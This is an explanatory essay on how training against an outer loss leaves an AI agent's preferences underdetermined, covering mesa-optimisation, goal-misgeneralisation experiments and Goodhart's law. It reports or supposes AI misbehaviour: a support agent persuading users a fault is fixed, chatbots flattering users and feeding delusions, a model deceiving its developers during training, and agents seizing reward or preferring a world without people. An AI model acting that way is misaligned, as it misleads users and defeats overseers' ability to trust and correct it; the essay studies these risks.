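# Outer-loss training and the predictability of an AI agent's preferences as its capabilities grow

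## What does it mean to train on an outer loss, and what is claimed about the result?

Developers train most modern AI systems instead of writing out rules for what they should do. They choose a score for the system's behaviour, called the outer loss, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the system until its behaviour scores well. The score is "outer" because it depends on what the system does and not on any goal the system may have inside it. It is a "loss" because by convention it measures errors, so lower is better. A reward is the same kind of score with the sign reversed, so higher is better.

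Many of these systems now work as agents that choose among actions, make plans and carry them out over many steps. Such an agent has to rank its options, and "preference" here means that ranking. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that training on an outer loss gives developers little control over an agent's preferences. They say these preferences can fit the score throughout training but depart from it later, in ways that are hard to foresee, once the agent is more capable and has many more options. The dispute is over whether preferences will depart from the score, whether anyone can predict in which direction, and whether developers can correct the preferences.

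### How training changes a system

A neural network passes data through layers of simple arithmetic units. Each connection between units has a strength, a number that engineers call a weight or parameter, and current models have billions or trillions of them, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*. An untrained network produces noise. To improve it, the training program feeds it an example, looks at the output and computes the loss, a single number. Calculus then yields, for every weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. The list of all these slopes is the gradient, and the program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

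$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. Gradient descent repeats this step.

The method needs a loss that changes smoothly, so trainers may have to use a substitute for the measure they care about. A machine-learning textbook published by Manning gives the standard example, accuracy. Each answer is either right or wrong, so a tiny change in the weights usually leaves accuracy unchanged and provides no training signal. Trainers therefore use cross-entropy, a smooth substitute that tends to improve as accuracy does.

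At no point in this loop does anyone choose the mechanism that ends up producing the behaviour. Engineers do write ordinary, readable code, but *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), points out that this code is the machinery for tuning the numbers and not the AI that results. In that sense the process is black-box optimisation: it improves a score without specifying, or revealing, how the system earns it. (Numerical analysts more often keep the phrase for methods that use no gradients. Gradient descent is not black-box in their sense.)

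Developers of language models apply the procedure in stages. In pre-training, the model reads a vast amount of text and predicts each next word, or piece of a word. The loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The loss is about 0.69 if the model gave that word an even chance, and about 4.6 if it gave it one chance in a hundred. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, these are scored, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from an automatic check, as with a maths answer or a piece of code, or from people's judgements. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the use of people's judgements to fields where designing a reward function by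 hand is hard. In the technical literature on this method, "preferences" refers to those of the human raters, not those of the trained agent.

### Why the score depends on behaviour and not on motives

Take a simple loss that averages over $n$ training situations $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(x_i, f_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

$f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's output in situation $x_i$, and $\ell$ is the function used to score it. The weights affect the loss only through these outputs, so two networks that give the same outputs in all $n$ situations have exactly the same loss, even if they work differently inside. Suppose one assistant gives good answers because it ranks helping the user highest, and another gives the same answers because it ranks the user's approval highest. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page of the book's supplement, uses nearly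 the same pair to argue that the training data of language models do not clearly separate the two. Something other than the loss then determines which assistant training produces.

In principle, developers could try to score motives directly, because a loss can include measurements of a network's internal activity. Yudkowsky objects in "AGI Ruin" (2022), a numbered list of reasons for pessimism on MIRI's website, that training against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that the detector misses. The detectors are also weak. Bengio and colleagues report that techniques for explaining a model's inner workings rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead when people use them wrongly. The failure to measure motives is therefore a limit of present tools and practice, and it has not been proved for every possible training method.

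### The vocabulary of inner and outer alignment

Most writing on the gap between a score and a trained system's own goal uses terms from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). They first distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched through possible tools for one that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. They define an optimiser strictly, as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it.

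Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights. Most of the networks it produces are not optimisers. An image classifier, for example, makes few errors without searching for ways to make few errors. But a network could come to run its own search, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and picking the best. Gradient descent is then called the base optimiser, and its criterion, the outer loss, is the base objective. The network is called a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" was proposed as an opposite of "meta"), and the criterion it uses to pick plans is the mesa-objective. Programmers specify only the base objective. The mesa-objective is whatever objective training happened to find that gave good performance.

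Outer alignment and inner alignment can fail independently. Outer alignment is the match between the base objective and what the programmers intend. It fails when the score rewards the wrong thing. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at answering correctly. Inner alignment is the match between the mesa-objective and the base objective, and it can fail even when the score rewards exactly what the programmers intend.

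Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so an agent that pursues doors and an agent that pursues red things earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the second agent may navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door. They call such an agent pseudo-aligned, meaning that its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not across other situations. Researchers have since observed this type of failure in real trained agents and call it goal misgeneralisation.

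Much of the later argument rests on their passing remark that, once training has finished, the base objective (the outer loss) affects an agent's actions only through its earlier effect on the weights. A mesa-optimiser computes its actions from its mesa-objective.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" leaves unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for coherent goals. According to the paper, the machine-learning systems of 2019 produced no dangerous mesa-optimisers, and nobody knew whether later ones would. It adds that developers might never need to solve inner alignment if they could prevent mesa-optimisers from arising.

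### What a preference is in a system without an explicit goal

A large language model may contain no search and no explicit objective in this strict sense. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think that this removes the danger, because they define wanting by behaviour. In *Resources for Chapter 3* of their book, they count an AI as wanting something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change. They leave open whether it feels anything. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Soares gives the example of a blender that spits out oranges, crawls to the pantry, loads itself with apples and plugs itself in. It would start to seem apt to say that this blender wants to blend apples, though nobody says so of an ordinary one.

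A preference here is whatever in the agent ranks the outcomes or actions open to it, as shown by its choices across many situations. The forms it can take include a mesa-objective and a loose bundle of habits and impulses. The book predicts something closer to the bundle, and *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* explains the flattery of some chatbots as a basic impulse that training reinforced, with no plan behind it.

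A definition this broad risks becoming empty. Hubinger and colleagues saw this problem when they defined a "behavioural objective" as the objective that a perfect observer would infer from a system's behaviour. Every object has one by this definition. A bottle cap's objective is to behave like a bottle cap, and knowing that doesn't help anyone predict what it will do. It seems useful to talk about an agent's preferences only when a fairly short description of what it favours accounts for many of its choices and predicts new ones. If an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar situations fits no such description, the agent has stopped working rather than acquired a strange preference.

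### How the claim developed

The worry is older than the terms Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019. They meant those terms to replace "optimization daemons", which came from earlier discussions of humans and evolution and which they found misleading. They claimed only that a mismatch between the objectives is possible and that it would be dangerous in a capable system.

In item 16 of his 2022 list "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky claims that training hard on an exact loss does not create a representation of that loss inside the AI that the AI keeps pursuing in changed environments. He draws an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who mostly pursue other things. He also argues on theoretical grounds that a search with limited resources will first find solutions that score well without being aimed at the score. Elsewhere on the list, he adds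 that a rise in intelligence is itself a drastic distribution shift, meaning a change from the situations seen in training, because it opens new options in the world and new ways of thinking inside the agent.

The failure in item 16, where an agent does not match the loss it was trained on, is a reason to doubt that the agent's preferences match human intentions, which is what matters in the end. It does not prove that they differ, because an agent could fail to represent the loss and still prefer what its developers intended. On reflection, developers do not even want an agent that pursues the score for its own sake. According to item 18 of the same list, a powerful agent that did so would kill people to secure its reward signal.

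The best-known version of the argument is chapter 4 of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". The book's companion material no longer refers to internal search, and its main claim is now unpredictability. It argues that gradient descent takes whatever mechanism most easily produces more useful behaviour, which results in a tangle of drives. The economist Robin Hanson, who criticised the book in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, paraphrased its core thesis as the claim that knowing how training shaped a mind is little help in predicting what it will want outside that training.

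### Five steps that can stand or fall separately

Put together from these sources, the claim has five steps.

1. The score leaves several preferences open. Many different rankings would have produced equally good behaviour in training; call them the training-compatible preferences.
2. New options separate them. As capabilities grow, so does the option space, the set of actions and plans that the agent can find and carry out, and it comes to include choices on which those rankings disagree.
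3. The agent stays competent when they separate. It pursues its preference with skill and does not merely malfunction.
4. Nobody can say in advance which preference results.
5. The result is bad for people.

The maze shows how independent these claims are. If the agent got lost whenever a door was blue, its preference for red would hardly matter. And if its developers could foresee that preference, they could prevent the problem by adding blue doors to the training mazes, even if everything else in the argument were true.

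The last two steps seem to conflict, because it is unclear how anyone could know that an unknown preference will be bad. Knowing this requires a claim about nearly all the candidate preferences, and Yudkowsky makes one. The text on MIRI's site combines the thesis that intelligence can serve almost any goal with the thesis that almost any goal gives a capable agent reason to acquire resources and resist interference. The book argues for the claim in a separate chapter. *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?* explains that chapter 4 covers preferences at least slightly different from what anyone intended, and chapter 5 argues that such small differences are enough for an AI to prefer a world without people. A reader can therefore be convinced by chapter 4 without accepting chapter 5.

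Harm on that scale also requires more than a bad preference. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for a loss of control over AI: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the opportunity. They report that experts disagree widely about how likely this is, with some considering it implausible and others taking seriously outcomes as extreme as human extinction. Another, unstated assumption is that nobody corrects the preference in time. Yudkowsky defends this assumption by arguing that after the first serious failure of a sufficiently powerful system, there is no chance to try again.

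The philosopher Joe Carlsmith partly agrees. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay he wrote shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic, he doubts that trained preferences must be alien, since pre-training on human text supplies concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early on. He still thinks it quite plausible that the preferences will be strange, which would make them harder to predict. He also grants that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong long-term goals would leave a world worth roughly nothing by human standards.

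He disagrees about what developers need, arguing that safety can rest on preferences about actions, such as an aversion to deceiving people or resisting shutdown. These preferences need not be exactly right, but they must hold on the dangerous inputs that the agent actually meets. He thus accepts much of the first four steps but disputes the fifth. He still thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to turn down chances at power, even if it might work.

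## Why does a good training score leave an agent's preferences open?

Because a loss scores only the choices an agent makes in the training situations, training cannot rule out a preference that leads to good choices there, whatever it would lead to elsewhere. The disagreement is over which of the remaining preferences the agent ends up with, which depends on how the training method searches among them.

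### The preferences that survive training

Write a preference as a function $U$ that gives a number to every action $a$ open to the agent in situation $x$. The agent takes the action with the highest number:

$$\pi_U(x) = \arg\max_{a \in A(x)} U(x,a)$$

The training-compatible preferences are then the set

$$C = \{\, U : L(\pi_U) \le L_{\min} + \varepsilon \,\}$$

Here $L(\pi_U)$ is the training loss of an agent that chooses by $U$, $L_{\min}$ is the lowest loss any agent could reach, and $\varepsilon$ is the excess over $L_{\min}$ that the developers will accept. If two preferences pick the same action in every training situation, they have the same loss, so either both belong to $C$ or neither does. This also holds in reinforcement learning, where an agent's actions affect which situations it meets next, because identical choices lead to the same situations with the same probabilities.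 Where the loss scores probabilities, as in text prediction, two agents must assign the same probability to every option, not just give the same option the highest probability.

Agents with different preferences can all earn a perfect training score, as the maze with red doors shows. Suppose an agent values an object at $d$ if it is a door, plus $r$ if it is red, and values doing nothing at zero. Every training maze contains one red door, worth $d + r$, so the agent earns the full reward whenever $d + r > 0$. In a maze with a blue door and a red key, its choice depends on whether $d$ is greater than $r$, which the sign of $d + r$ doesn't determine. For example, an agent with $d = 3$ and $r = -2$ dislikes red things but would still have passed every training maze.

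Once such agents behave well, gradient descent does nothing to separate them. By the chain rule of calculus, the gradient is

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i^{\top}\, \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f_\theta(x_i)}$$

$J_i$ measures how the output in situation $x_i$ changes with each weight, and the other factor measures how the loss changes with that output. When no small change in any output would lower the loss, the second factor is zero in every term, so the weights stop changing regardless of which mechanism produced the outputs.

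Before that point, the mechanism does matter. Two networks with identical outputs but different internals have different $J_i$, so the same errors can change their weights in different ways. Trainers also often add a penalty on large weights, which distinguishes between networks that behave alike, but according to the size of their weights rather than their preferences. Such effects make up a method's inductive bias, its tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. This bias determines which of the preferences compatible with a good score the agent ends up with, but it is a separate question whether anyone knows the bias well enough to predict them.

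### A lemma on ambiguous training

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this reasoning. The paper is mainly about whether training can make an AI report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers cannot observe, but it proves a lemma that applies to goals in general.

They represent the agent's surroundings as a diagram of variables and the causal influences between them. A distribution shift is a change in how some of the variables behave, such as when a weather-reporting AI moves from a region where temperatures average 10°C to one where they average 20°C. An agent is a rule that gives a policy, or way of choosing actions, for each shift. It is robustly capable on a set of conditions if its policy is the best possible under each of them.

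The lemma uses two definitions. Let $S$ be the set of conditions available in training, $U$ the training objective and $\tilde U$ some other objective. Training is ambiguous between $U$ and $\tilde U$ if, under every condition in $S$, exactly the same policies are best for both. $\tilde U$ diverges substantially from $U$ if, under some condition, every policy that is best for $\tilde U$ scores very badly on $U$.

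Suppose a training method may output any agent that is robustly capable on $S$. If training is ambiguous between $U$ and a substantially divergent $\tilde U$, the method may output an agent that misgeneralises. Such an agent performs perfectly on $S$, but under some new condition it competently pursues $\tilde U$ and scores very badly on $U$.

The proof uses an agent that is optimal for $\tilde U$ under all conditions, both inside and outside $S$. Because of the ambiguity, its policies on $S$ are also optimal for $U$, so it counts as robustly capable in training and the method may output it. Because of the divergence, it does very badly on $U$ under some condition outside $S$.

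The proof is short, and its result depends almost entirely on its assumptions, above all that the training method is indifferent. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. The conclusion is therefore only that a bad outcome is possible. The lemma applies equally to a method that instils the wrong goal once in a billion runs and to one that does so every time. Exact ambiguity is also a strong assumption, since it fails if the two objectives favour different policies in even one training situation. Finally, the proof assumes agents that are optimal under all conditions, and no real agent is.

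The lemma is more useful as a guide to what would have to change. Developers can add training situations in which the objectives disagree, or learn something about the training method or the agent's internals that lets them exclude the wrong goal.

Adding situations to the training set is sometimes hard, as Friedl and colleagues illustrate with computer code. Suppose an engineer labels snippets as correct or incorrect, an AI learns to give the same labels, and every label in the training set is right. The AI may have learned to predict whether code is correct, or it may have learned to predict what the engineer would say. These predictions differ on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. The engineer cannot label that code correctly, so developers cannot rule out the second possibility by adding it to the training set.

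The result is stronger if the engineer makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict. Under some further technical conditions, every robustly capable agent then gives the engineer's answer instead of its own best guess at the truth. With perfect labels, this outcome is no longer certain, but they cannot rule it out as long as the method is indifferent.

### Search order and the squirrel

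The lemma treats the surviving preferences alike, but a real search finds them in some order. Yudkowsky's theoretical argument in item 16 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin* relies on that order.

The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies uses squirrels to explain this. Food is scarce in winter, so ancestral squirrels with even a slight instinct to hide nuts were a little more likely to live until spring and mate. Over many generations, this produced squirrels with a compulsion to hoard. These squirrels need not know that hoarding helps them have offspring, and plausibly do not even know that it will provide food later.

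A squirrel that wanted only to pass on its genes, and hid nuts as part of a plan, might well do better than a real one, since it would choose safe hiding places that it could remember. The supplement mentions a few studies in which squirrels left more than 70 per cent of their hidden nuts unrecovered. But a planning squirrel needs a brain that understands winter, eating, mating and the links between them, and its ancestors had to survive the winter before any such brain existed. The instinct was far easier to evolve, because even a weak version helped straight away.

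The argument carries over to gradient descent because each small step changes the model in whatever way lowers the loss now. A mechanism that helps as soon as it begins to form therefore has an advantage over one that needs several working parts before it helps. An impulse to flatter users can earn better ratings immediately, whereas working out what would benefit a user and doing it requires much more understanding. Once the impulse earns most of the available reward, few errors remain, so there is little pressure to replace it.

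When mechanisms acquired in this way fail, the failure can show what they respond to. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, but in studies the supplement mentions, they ignored visible leaks that people had silenced. The sound is a proxy for leaks because the two went together in the beavers' past.

It is less clear how far this applies to language models. The squirrel's ancestors acquired the drive before they could have had the concepts, but a language model gets the concepts first. As Carlsmith points out, pre-training on human text supplies concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early. By the time developers start to reward a model for good answers, "help the user" may be as easy for training to find as "please the user", and the search-order argument then gives no strong reason to expect one over the other. Chatbots' flattery is also weak evidence that the argument applies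 to language models. If human raters liked flattering answers, the score rewarded flattery, so the example shows a flawed score rather than an agent that departed from a good one.

The supplement gives a fallback argument that does not depend on the order of discovery. Even if gradient descent could produce only far-sighted planners without shallow instincts, the training data would still not distinguish helping users from winning their approval. Like the lemma, this argument shows that the wrong goal is possible, but not how likely it is.

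### Turner's account of reward

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout, agrees that trained agents will generally not pursue their loss. He denies that this is a failure. His account starts from what a reward does during training. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, when an agent in situation $x$ takes action $a$ and receives reward $R$, the weights change by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta \, R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)$$

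The gradient on the right points in the direction that makes action $a$ more likely, and the reward sets how far the weights move in that direction. If someone rewards a robot for putting away rubbish, training strengthens whatever computation led it to do so, and that computation will be more active in similar situations. Nothing in the formula puts a representation of $R$ inside the agent or makes the agent seek $R$.

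In the essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Turner compares the loss to a chisel, which does not have to look like the statue. In his example, a trainer teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs starts by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer does not care about lifted paws but uses the treat to shape the dog's later behaviour, and a reward that "represented" the goal more faithfully might work less well. Turner thinks it is confused to ask whether a loss function matches human values, because a loss is a source of updates and not a goal.

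In his reply to item 16, which draws an analogy with evolution, Turner argues that a single human life is a much closer comparison to AI training, because the brain has circuits that deliver reward and a person learns from them step by step. People do not grow up to maximise the activity of those circuits. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends, for example, is not maximising it. By the standard of inner alignment, he and everyone who loves their family count as failures. Turner concludes that a mismatch with the training signal is the only process known to have produced human values, and that developers should try to bring about the right mismatch instead of trying to prevent one.

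He adds an example of what a better match might look like, from a 1986 medical article. A woman with chronic pain had an electrode in her brain and a device that let her stimulate herself. The stimulation was so pleasurable that over two years she lost interest in her husband and children, often neglected her hygiene and spent whole days pressing its button.

The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky also thinks that a powerful agent devoted to its own reward signal would be lethal. Turner says the main difficulty is that loss signals might instil values nobody wanted, and he grants that nobody knows how to reliably give a superintelligent agent human-compatible values. His account does not shrink the set $C$, because different rewards, or the same rewards in a different order, can produce different preferences that look alike throughout training. But it replaces the question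 of whether an agent pursues its loss with the better question of which rewards, given when and to what kind of network, produce which values.

Human lives show that learning from reward can produce values other than reward, but not that a different kind of learner would end up with values close to human ones. Human values look good to humans because humans judge them by those same values. TurnTrout accepts that differences between brains and AI systems weaken the comparison between human learning and AI training, but thinks evolution is even less like AI training. If he is right that rewards build on whatever is already in the network, an agent's preferences should depend on its whole training history and not only on the last objective, which experiments can test.

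### Early demonstrations

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022), reported the first clear demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in trained agents. Their best-known agent played CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles in randomly generated levels. The agent was rewarded for reaching a coin, which was at the far right of every training level. An agent could therefore earn the reward in training by pursuing either the coin or the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before.

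They then repeated the training with the coin in a random place in some of the levels, and moving it in about 2 per cent of them was enough to make the failure much rarer. If a share $q$ of the levels separates two preferences, an agent with the wrong one loses at most a share $q$ of the reward. At $q = 0$, training doesn't push the agent towards the coin, but any positive share gives a small push that adds up over millions of steps. A few altered levels can therefore be enough to separate two preferences if the developer knows which two to separate. Training by minimax regret is designed to find such levels automatically.

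Rohin Shah and colleagues collected further cases the same year in *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals*. In one, an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. During training, it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the new partner and kept following it even as it received penalties.

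Another case involved Gopher, a large language model. The researchers showed it ten examples in which it asked the user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated a simple sum. Given a sum with no unknowns, it asked an unnecessary question before answering. The examples were in the prompt and no weights changed, so the ambiguity comes from learning from examples and does not depend on gradient descent.

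Earlier work on language had already tested how much the result of training depends on chance. For *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, published in 2020, Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen fine-tuned BERT, a pre-trained language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the final layer. All 100 copies had nearly the same accuracy on the usual test, between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent.

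The researchers then used a test designed to catch models that rely on word overlap. One kind of question was whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". The copies' accuracy on these questions ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. These models only classified sentences and had no preferences in any interesting sense. Still, chance details of a run determined which of several equally successful rules each copy learned, and the ordinary score was almost no help in predicting which one.

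### Goals learned in sequence

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) is the fullest study of which preference emerges. It is directly relevant to Turner's account because some of its agents learned one goal and then another.

Each agent saw a picture of a maze, eight squares by eight, and could move up, down, left or right. The maze contained an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching the object earned a reward of 1, and every other step carried a penalty of 0.1. Each stage of training lasted 3 million steps, with a new maze for each attempt. Three colours and four shapes made twelve possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal, then trained copies of these twelve on each of the eight red or black goals, for a total of 108 agents. For part of the analysis they added 190 more, most of which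 had trained with a second object in the maze as a distractor that earned no reward.

The researchers tested every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. One new colour and two new shapes brought the total to 24 objects, which form 276 pairs, and each agent made 100 attempts at each pair. An agent that has met only one object at a time has never had to choose between objects. A perfect training score requires only that it rank its goal above doing nothing. Exactly half of all possible rankings of the 24 objects and doing nothing meet this requirement, so a perfect score rules out only the other half.

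The agents' choices in these tests were largely predictable. Brown and Young gave each object a score, as chess federations do with players, so that the difference between two scores sets the odds of an agent choosing one object over the other. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, they correctly predicted the more popular object 89.73 per cent of the time. By the standard of the previous section, these are real preferences, because a short description accounts for many choices and predicts new ones.

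Training left these preferences open, yet they followed clear patterns. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but this depended on the goal. The agent trained on a red cross went mainly for crosses, while the agent trained on a red diamond went mainly for red things. Black, also the colour of the maze walls, mattered least.

An agent's earlier training also affected its final preferences. Features of its first goal kept much of their value after training on a second goal, even if that goal lacked them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and the new goal's other feature gained little value. For example, an agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red more, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on red crosses. Reversing the order of training on two goals with a shared feature could change the final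 preferences considerably.

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a simple model. Each object has a value, the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training raises the value of the goal until it reaches a ceiling $V$. In the basic case without a distractor, their equations give the following change in the value of any object $o$ when an agent trains to the end on goal $g$:

$$v_{\text{new}}(o) = v_{\text{old}}(o) + \big(V - v_{\text{old}}(g)\big)\, \frac{o^{\top} K g}{g^{\top} K g}$$

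The researchers fitted $K$, a table of similarities between features, to their data. A feature with a high entry for itself, such as the cross, gets a large share of the available value. The bracket is the gap between the goal's present value and the ceiling. If an earlier stage has already made red valuable, a red cross starts closer to the ceiling, so there is less value to distribute and the cross gains little.

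The fitted similarities make it possible to work the red examples through. If every value starts at zero, which simplifies their fitted model slightly, the results as shares of $V$ are these:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| Red diamond only | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

In the first and last rows, red and cross add up to 1, so both agents value a red cross at the ceiling and would do equally well in training on red crosses. They value almost everything else differently. Offered a blue cross and a red ring, the first agent would tend to choose the cross and the other the ring. By this calculation, the agent with two stages of training would even prefer a red diamond, worth 1.17, to the red cross it trained on last.

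The full model uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, whose networks have 4.8 million weights each. Brown and Young measured its error as the divergence between predicted and observed choices, where zero is perfect. The error was 0.15, compared with 0.37 for a guess that gives every outcome equal odds. When they fitted the model only to agents trained in one stage and used it to predict the choices of agents trained in two, the error was 0.19, compared with 0.38 for equal odds and 0.26 for a version that considered only the last stage. So the earlier stage clearly still affected the agents' choices, as expected from Turner's account. The order of the stages mattered less, since a version that ignored it had an error of 0.20.

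The model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71 per cent of clear-cut pairs. When Brown and Young excluded attempts in which an agent reached neither object, to look only at relative preferences, the figure was 79.03 per cent. Both figures come from the data they used to fit the model, but the error hardly rose when they held out a quarter of the training histories.

This result gives some support to each side of the larger dispute. Agents with the same final training and equally good scores can want different things, as the argument about training-compatible preferences implies. But most of their choices could still be predicted from their training history together with data from many similar agents.

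Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with a single random seed, so they could not directly measure the variation between runs that McCoy, Min and Linzen found to be so large. Brown and Young argue that their many similar training histories partly make up for this, but measuring the variation directly would require many runs of the same history.

### From mazes to general agents

Researchers built CoinRun's fixed coin and the one-object mazes to be ambiguous, so the failures in them are weak evidence of how often ordinary training goes wrong. Training an assistant on millions of varied tasks will distinguish between many possible preferences, even if the developer doesn't try to do this. These experiments can't show how many preferences would remain indistinguishable, or whether they would differ in ways that matter.

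Brown and Young also knew everything an agent in their mazes could want. They could test every pair of objects because they had drawn them all, and their model adds up the values of colours and shapes because the objects have no other features. They acknowledge that goals in other settings may not break down so neatly. For an agent that writes software or runs a business, nobody has a list of the features it might have learned to value, and a simple remedy like moving the coin works only if developers have already thought of the feature they need to vary.

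Their agents also began as random numbers, without any concepts. A language model already has many concepts when its reward training starts, which probably makes the intended goal easier to find. They also make some unintended goals easier to find, because a model that understands honesty can also understand what a rater will believe.

According to item 17 of the list published by MIRI, good behaviour in training might come from a system that behaves well deliberately to fool its developers. Such a system would need to know that it has developers and that they are watching. A maze agent, which is a network that maps pictures of mazes to four directions, has no use for that knowledge, so neither its good behaviour nor its failures are evidence about whether a system with that knowledge would deceive its developers.

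Most importantly for the claim about growing capabilities, the agents in these experiments did not become more capable between training and testing. The researchers changed only the agents' surroundings, by moving the coin, swapping the partner or adding a second object. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with an agent that discovers more and more that it can do, even if its surroundings stay the same.

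## Why do more options separate preferences that looked the same?

An agent picks the best option it can find, so its choices can change when it finds more options, even if its preferences and surroundings stay the same. Two preferences that agreed on every old option may disagree on a new one. How much harm this does, if any, depends on what the new options are like.

### One more option for a support agent

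Suppose an AI agent handles support requests for software, and a user reports a fault. At first the agent can ignore the fault, partly fix it, or fix it completely. Later it becomes persuasive enough to convince the user that nothing is wrong.

| Option | Problems solved | User's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the fault | 0 | 0 |
| Half fix it | 1 | 1 |
| Fix it | 2 | 2 |
| Persuade the user that all is well | 0 | 3 |

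With only the first three options, an agent that values solved problems and an agent that values approval both fix the fault. They also rank the three options in the same order, so testers who offered them every pair, as Brown and Young did with objects in mazes, would see no difference. Once persuasion is available, the first agent still fixes the fault, but the second persuades the user, which raises approval from 2 to 3 and lowers the number of problems solved from 2 to 0.

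Giving an agent more options can never make its choice worse by its own ranking, because the old options are still there, but it can make the choice worse by any other ranking.

An agent could also value both things. Give solved problems a weight $w$ and approval a weight $1 - w$. Fixing the fault is then worth 2 whatever $w$ is, and persuading is worth $3(1-w)$, so the agent persuades only if $w$ is below one third. But suppose the agent gets better at persuasion and can earn an approval of $m$. It now persuades whenever

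$$w < 1 - \frac{2}{m}$$

If $m$ is 20, even an agent that puts 85 per cent of its weight on solved problems will persuade. A preference that was close enough at one level of ability is no longer close enough at another. This depends on approval having no ceiling. If users rate the agent on a scale that stops at 3, any weight above one third is always enough.

Long plans can magnify a small error in a similar way. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that gets a large reward $M$ for reaching its goal and, by mistake, a reward of $M/20$ for each step it spends in a state that is useful only for getting there. Reaching the goal commits the agent to a very long wait before it can try again. An agent that maximises its average reward therefore stays in the useful state and never reaches the goal.

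On the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares discusses a real case in which chatbots encouraged the delusions of users with psychosis. He supposes that nobody who gave a thumbs-up in training was prone to psychosis. Flattering users and helping them would then have earned similar ratings until the chatbot met people it could flatter far more. He grants that it is unclear whether the ratings or the learned drive was at fault. The case differs from the support agent's because the new opportunities came from new users rather than new abilities. As an example of an agent making its own opportunities, he gives people, who liked sweet food and later invented junk food.

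### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart said of monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. The better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives the example of colonial Hanoi, where the government paid a bounty for rat tails. The bounty worked only until rat catchers began to cut off the tails and release the rats to breed instead of killing them.

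Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which this can happen, and several can occur at once:

- Regressional: the measure contains some noise, so choosing whatever scores highest also selects for noise.
- Extremal: very high scores lie in a region where the measure and the goal are related differently. A gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit is accurate on most days and misleading in a storm.
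- Causal: someone acts on the measure in a way that bypasses the goal, like a teacher who raises pupils' marks without teaching them anything.
- Adversarial: another party with its own goal exploits the measure, as the rat catchers did.

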